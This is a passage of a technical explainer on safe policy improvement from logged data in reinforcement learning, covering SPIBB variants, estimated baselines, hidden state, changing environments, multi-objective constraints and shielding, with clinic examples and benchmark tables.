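where E is the average squared amount by which f violates the value equation for π on the logged transitions. The actor then chooses the policy with the highest L under the critic's response. At β = 0 the critic ignores the rewards and the actor can only imitate the baseline. A larger β forces the critic to fit the data.

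With an unlimited log, the proof that the new policy is no worse than the baseline takes three steps:

1. The true value function Q_π of a policy π has E = 0, and L(π, Q_π) equals (1 − γ)[ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_b, M)].
2. If the critic can choose Q_π, its minimum is no higher than this. The advantage that it reports is therefore never more than the true one.
3. If the actor can choose the baseline, it can get L = 0, because the baseline has no advantage over itself under any f. The best policy therefore has L ≥ 0, and by step 2 its return is at least the baseline's.

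This holds for every β ≥ 0 and any number of states. As with robust baseline regret, it depends on evaluating both policies in the same way, here with the same f.

With a limited log, the averages contain errors. Suppose that there are K combinations of policies and critics, all values lie between 0 and V_max, and the log holds n independent transitions from the baseline's discounted visits. For β = 0, Hoeffding's inequality and the three steps give

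ζ = (2V_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (2 / n) · ln( 2K / δ ) )

A further error arises for larger β, because E is not exactly zero on a limited log, even for the true value function. The formula doesn't contain the number of states, but ln K can be large for a neural network. The helicopter network has about 8,800 weights, so at 32 bits per weight the critics alone make ln K about 195,000. With V_max = 1, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, a tolerance of 0.1 would then require about 63 billion transitions. Counting bits is a crude measure of a network's flexibility, and finer measures can give lower figures.

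The promise also depends on the critic being able to represent the true value function of every policy the actor might choose, which can't be checked from the log. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have illness 1 and half have illness 2. Drug A gives a reward of 1 for illness 1 and 0 for illness 2, while drug B gives 0.9 for illness 2 and 0 for illness 1. The doctors always choose correctly, so their average reward is 0.95. In the log, every patient on A has a reward of 1 and every patient on B has a reward of 0.9. With a large β, a critic that can't distinguish the illnesses must fit these figures, so it estimates an advantage of 0.05 for giving everyone A, which would actually lower the average to 0.5.

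Unlimited data would not correct this mistake, but a test on held-out episodes could. If the log records the illness, importance sampling gives patients with illness 1 a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0, because the others never received A. The new policy's estimated return is then 0.5, so the clinic keeps its doctors' policy.

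## What happens when the assumptions fail or an unchanged average return is not enough?

SPIBB's safety theorem assumes that the user knows the baseline policy's action probabilities and that this policy produced the log. It also assumes that the recorded state contains everything relevant to what happens next, and that the environment will not change. A clinic that wants to improve on its doctors' decisions may meet none of these conditions.

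### A baseline that nobody wrote down

Doctors record which treatment they gave, but not how likely they were to give it. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, replace the unknown probabilities with the frequencies in the log:

π̂_b(a | s) = N(s, a) / N(s)

N(s) is the number of visits to state s. In states that do not appear in the log, the estimate π̂_b gives every action the same probability. SPIBB then runs as before, with π̂_b in place of π_b.

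If an algorithm is safe with tolerance ζ and failure probability δ when it knows the baseline, their theorem gives the estimated version a failure probability of δ + 2δ′ and a tolerance of

ζ + (2R_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (3 |S| |A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / (2N) )

Here N is the number of recorded episodes, and the user chooses δ′. The extra term covers the difference in return between the estimated baseline and the true one, so raising SPIBB's count threshold does not reduce it. Simão and colleagues point out that if it did, a user could take an empty log, pretend an optimal policy had produced it, and expect a safe improvement on that policy.

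In the grid with 25 states and 4 actions, the extra term is 5.0 for 10,000 episodes and δ′ = 0.025, although no return there exceeds 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 25 million episodes. The proof also has an informal step, which applies SPIBB's guarantee to π̂_b as if that policy was fixed before the log was collected, although π̂_b comes from the log.

The measured loss is much smaller than the bound, but it depends on the size of the log. In random environments with 50 states, SPIBB's worst results were about the same with the estimated baseline as with the true one once the log held around 100 episodes. With fewer episodes they were clearly worse. The helicopter test shows the same pattern. For each log size, the researchers generated 1,000 logs and compared the new policies with the baseline's mean return of 2.27:

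| Method | Baseline | Mean, 3,000 transitions | Worse than baseline | Mean, 10,000 transitions | Worse than baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB | Known | 2.85 | 7.2% | 3.34 | 0.8% |
| SPIBB | Estimated | 2.29 | 41.8% | 2.97 | 2.7% |
| Soft-SPIBB | Known | 2.99 | 1.0% | 3.54 | 0% |
| Soft-SPIBB | Estimated | 2.48 | 24.0% | 3.30 | 0.4% |

Here, a neural network estimated the baseline by learning to predict the logged actions. The estimated policy had a mean return of only 1.47 with the small logs and 1.88 with the larger ones. SPIBB therefore fell back on a policy worse than the baseline. With 3,000 transitions, both methods still had a higher mean return than the baseline, but a user who had asked for δ = 0.05 would have been badly misled.

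### A log from a different policy

A hospital may want to improve its own policy using another hospital's records. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because its proof requires the baseline's uncertain actions to appear in the log as often as the baseline would choose them.

Suppose the standard treatment cures 60% of patients. The log comes from a hospital that gave 200 patients a new drug, but gave only five of them the aftercare that the baseline prescribes. With N∧ = 20, the drug counts as well observed and the aftercare as uncertain, so SPIBB copies the baseline's aftercare and estimates the drug's cure rate from those five patients. If the drug with this aftercare actually cures half of all patients, there is a 19% chance that at least four of the five recovered, in which case SPIBB would switch everyone to the drug and the cure rate would drop from 60% to 50%. If the baseline had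 produced the log, all 200 patients would have received its aftercare, and the chance of this mistake would be about 0.2%.

When Laroche and colleagues used a random policy to collect the logs in their grid, SPIBB had trouble only with low thresholds and very small logs. This was a lenient test, because a policy that picks all four actions equally often also tries the baseline's actions often. A data-collection policy that avoids those actions would be a harder test.

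Importance sampling works even if a policy other than the baseline produced the log, because the weights can use that policy's action probabilities. The hospital can therefore estimate the returns of both its own policy and the candidate, but the estimates have higher variance.

### Hidden state

A log can contain thousands of observations of every state-action pair and still mislead a learner if the recorded state omits something that affects the outcome. Suppose a clinic records only the current glucose reading. Its baseline policy leaves several hours between insulin doses, so when it gives a dose for a high reading, an earlier dose is still active in only 10% of cases. In those cases, the patient's blood sugar drops dangerously low. The log therefore shows a 10% risk from giving insulin at a high reading, and a learner may conclude that it should do so every time. Under that policy, an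 earlier dose might still be active half the time, which would raise the risk to 50%.

The 10% figure was correct for the baseline, but it is an average over two hidden situations, and the new policy changes how often each one occurs. More data of the same kind would only make the clinic more certain of that figure, which is wrong for the new policy.

One remedy is to add memory. *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (Simão, Suilen and Jansen, 2023) studies partially observable environments (POMDPs), in which the learner sees observations instead of states. It represents a policy as a finite-state controller, which has a fixed number of memory nodes, chooses actions according to the current node and observation, and updates the node by a fixed rule after each step. In the clinic, two nodes could stand for "insulin in the last four hours" and "no recent insulin".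 The algorithm treats each combination of node and observation as a state, counts how often each action occurs there, and runs SPIBB.

The guarantee requires a finite memory to be enough. Every history of more than k observations must be equivalent to some history of at most k, with the same expected rewards and the same probabilities for what follows. If Z is the set of observations and 𝒩 the set of memory nodes, the penalty for model errors becomes

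(4 V_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (2 / N∧) · ln( 2 |𝒩| |Z| |A| 2^|Z| / δ ) )

The exponent is |Z| rather than |𝒩||Z| because the update rule determines the next node once the observation is known. Extra memory therefore has little effect on the formula. With ten possible observations, remembering one more observation multiplies the number of nodes by up to 11, which adds at most 2.4 to the logarithm. But it also spreads the same data over up to 11 times as many state-action pairs, so fewer of them reach the threshold.

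Simão and colleagues tested the method on three small problems, with 500 logs per setting. In a maze that almost meets the memory condition, SPIBB was reliable even at N∧ = 5, with a drop only in the worst 1% of runs. In a voicemail task, the system must work out whether a user wants to keep a message. It can save the message, delete it, or ask the user, which loses 1 point and gives an unreliable answer. No finite memory is fully sufficient for this task. When the baseline and the new policy both used only the latest answer, SPIBB did worse than the baseline, even with the threshold raised from 5 to 50. With more data, it settled on a deterministic policy that was worse than the randomised baseline, because randomness can partly make up for missing memory. SPIBB reliably improved on the baseline when the new policy could use one more observation and the threshold was higher.

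Memory can't recover information that was never logged. The method assumes that the baseline acts only on recorded observations, but doctors also see the patient. In the earlier example, doctors gave drug A for illness 1 and drug B for illness 2, and their average reward was 0.95. If the log doesn't record the illness, the estimated baseline gives each patient one of the drugs at random, and its average reward is about 0.48. SPIBB's fallback would then earn about half the doctors' average reward, even before the algorithm changed anything. Statisticians call this problem confounding. Importance sampling fails here too, because it needs the doctors' true action probabilities, which depend on the illness.

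### A changing environment

Suppose the share of patients who recover on a new drug has fallen steadily from 80% to 60% over 100 months, while the standard treatment has stayed at 65%. The drug's average over the whole log is 70%, so it will pass a test that assumes a fixed environment, although it is now the worse treatment.

Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, note that if the environment can change arbitrarily, no amount of past data limits a policy's future return. Limiting the change in the transitions doesn't help much. If the transition probabilities of each state-action pair change by at most ε_P in total between one episode and the next, and the rewards don't change, a policy's return can change by up to

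γ R_max ε_P / (1 − γ)²

per episode, and an example shows that this can really happen. At γ = 0.95, R_max = 1 and ε_P = 0.001, the limit is 0.38 per episode, so after 106 episodes the return could be anywhere in its possible range.

Chandak and colleagues therefore model the returns directly. They assume that each policy's return follows a smooth curve over time, such as a sum of a few sine and cosine waves, plus independent noise. Their algorithm, SPIN, uses importance sampling to estimate the return a candidate policy would have had in each past episode, then fits a curve to these estimates and extends it to future episodes. It measures the uncertainty by repeatedly flipping the signs of the fitting errors at random and refitting the curve. The candidate replaces the current policy only if the lower bound on its future return exceeds the upper bound on the current policy's.

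The confidence intervals have the promised coverage only asymptotically, as the log grows. The method also assumes that the change involves no sudden jumps and that the learner's actions don't cause it. The latter assumption fails if the drug loses its effect because the clinic's own prescriptions breed resistance.

In a simulated shop where customers' interests vary with the seasons, the permitted failure rate was 5%. The observed rates were:

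| Method | No change | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Test that assumes a fixed environment | 0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Forecast without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

The test that ignored the change failed most often when the change was slow. Fast changes made the returns so variable that this test rarely accepted a new policy. SPIN's failure rate slightly exceeded 5% at the two higher speeds, which its asymptotic guarantee allows.

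SPIN is also more cautious than necessary, because it bounds the two returns separately instead of forecasting their difference.

### When the baseline does harm

Even if every assumption holds, a new policy can pass the safety test while being as harmful as the baseline, and SPIBB can even preserve that harm. If the baseline gives a double dose in 5 of 100 visits to some state, and all five patients end up in hospital, SPIBB with N∧ = 20 keeps giving it at the same rate. Galesloot and colleagues object that SPIBB relies on the baseline being safe and doesn't limit how dangerous the resulting policy is.

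### Several objectives

A single average can also hide a trade-off. The aggressive insulin policy in the earlier example improved the average reward but raised dangerous lows from 0.1% to 2%. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) prevents this by giving each objective its own reward and requiring that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy loses no more than ζ on any of them.

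The user also sets a weight for each objective. The algorithm maximises the weighted sum in the estimated model, within Soft-SPIBB's budget β for changes to uncertain actions. It also applies the Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB constraint to each objective separately, which requires the new policy's actions in every state to be at least as good on average as the baseline's, according to action values from the estimated model. Badly chosen weights can therefore make the new policy less useful, but they can't worsen one objective beyond the tolerance to improve another.

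For rare harms, this tolerance has to be very small. If each dangerous low gets a reward of −1 on its own objective, the aggressive policy loses 0.019/(1 − γ) on that objective, or 0.38 at γ = 0.95, but would still pass with ζ = 1. The theorem bounds the loss on each objective by βV_max/(1 − γ), which is 400β here, so ruling out a loss of 0.38 requires a β below 0.001. In an environment with 100 state-action pairs and 10,000 observations of each, a β that small lets the algorithm move only about 1% of the probability from one action to another. The bound may also need correcting, because it has the same form as Soft-SPIBB's and uses values from the estimated model, and Scholl and colleagues found that the proof for a single objective handles such values incorrectly.

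Satija and colleagues also describe how to guarantee that a cost stays within a fixed limit, which matters when the baseline is harmful. The algorithm estimates the baseline's cost from the recorded episodes, subtracts the estimated improvement and adds a margin for errors. If the result exceeds the limit, the algorithm reports that it found no solution.

### Shielding

A shield removes dangerous actions before the algorithm looks for a better policy. Shields normally require a reliable model of the dangers, but Galesloot and colleagues build one from the log. The user has to list the unsafe states, the target states, and which transitions are possible. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

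1. It computes an interval for every transition probability, so that all intervals together contain the true values with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. For each action, it calculates the worst-case probability of reaching a target without passing through an unsafe state, if the policy takes the safest actions from then on.
3. It removes every action for which this probability is not above 1 − θ, where θ is the permitted risk.
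4. It shares out the baseline's probability for the removed actions equally among the remaining ones, and runs SPIBB with this shielded baseline.

In the example of the double dose, the shield could remove the action that SPIBB would have copied.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every action the shield permits leaves a way to reach a target with a risk of at most θ, but the policy need not follow it. Suppose the operator of a worn machine can stop it safely or run it for another hour, with a 10% risk of an accident. At θ = 0.2, the shield permits both actions, because running the machine for one more hour and then stopping carries a total risk of only 10%. A policy that runs the machine every hour therefore uses only permitted actions, yet it will eventually cause an accident. If running the machine earns a reward and stopping it doesn't, SPIBB may well select that policy. Galesloot and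 colleagues acknowledge that their shield ignores past risk, a simplification they make to keep the calculation tractable.

The improvement guarantee also changes, because the new policy is now compared with the shielded baseline, which may have a lower return than the original baseline. The shielded baseline didn't produce the log, so SPIBB's original theorem does not directly apply to this comparison.

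In tests on four benchmarks with 1,000 runs each, shielding helped most when logs were small. In a simplified Pac-Man with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs averaged a higher return than the unshielded runs as a whole, at every log size. On a frozen lake with holes, the shielded policies learned from small logs avoided the holes but failed to reach the goal. With large logs, shielded and unshielded policies performed about equally well.

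These gains are partly due to information about unsafe states and possible transitions that the unshielded methods didn't have. The formal guarantee probably contributed little with the smallest logs. In an environment with 400 possible transitions, if an action might lead straight to an unsafe state, the interval formula at δ = 0.1 needs about 113 observations of it, all harmless, before its worst-case risk drops below 20%. If no action in a state meets the threshold, the theorem doesn't apply, and the implementation permits the action closest to the threshold and any others nearly as good.

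### Certifying the training data

Some applications have a cost limit but no formula for the cost. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) uses only human-style judgements of which of two short clips looks safer and whether an episode went over its cost budget. The algorithm learns a safety score from the comparisons and ranks all recorded episodes by it. It then checks 200 randomly chosen episodes to decide how far down the ranking to select, and trains a policy to imitate the selected episodes.

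The certificate limits the share of unsafe episodes in the selection. At the settings in the main experiments, the algorithm has at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection in which more than 25% of the episodes are unsafe. The search starts with the top 15% of the ranking, which contains about 30 of the 200 checked episodes. If more than four of these are unsafe, the algorithm issues no certificate.

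This probability includes the cases in which the algorithm issues no certificate, as in the example of the hospital that tested a drug on five patients. For one simulated robot, the algorithm certified a selection in fewer than 1% of repeated draws, and all of those certificates were wrong.

The certificate also doesn't limit the cost of the trained policy. An episode can stay within budget by luck. If a risky manoeuvre causes an accident in one drive out of ten, the accident-free drives also include that manoeuvre, and a policy that imitates them will have accidents. Imitation errors can add to the cost. In the experiments, the policies met the cost budget on average in 12 of 15 tasks, but only four selections received a certificate. In a swimming task, only 14.5% of the selected episodes were unsafe, yet the policy's average cost was 59 with a budget of 20.

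The method also does not guarantee a higher reward. In one navigation task, it reduced the average cost from 51 to 14, within the budget of 25, but the reward fell from 7.45 to −0.10. Haroon and Fleming also computed direct bounds on the policies' average costs and confirmed that the policies were within budget on ten of the 15 tasks. They had to run the policies to compute these bounds, but the clinic cannot run a policy until it knows that the policy is safe.
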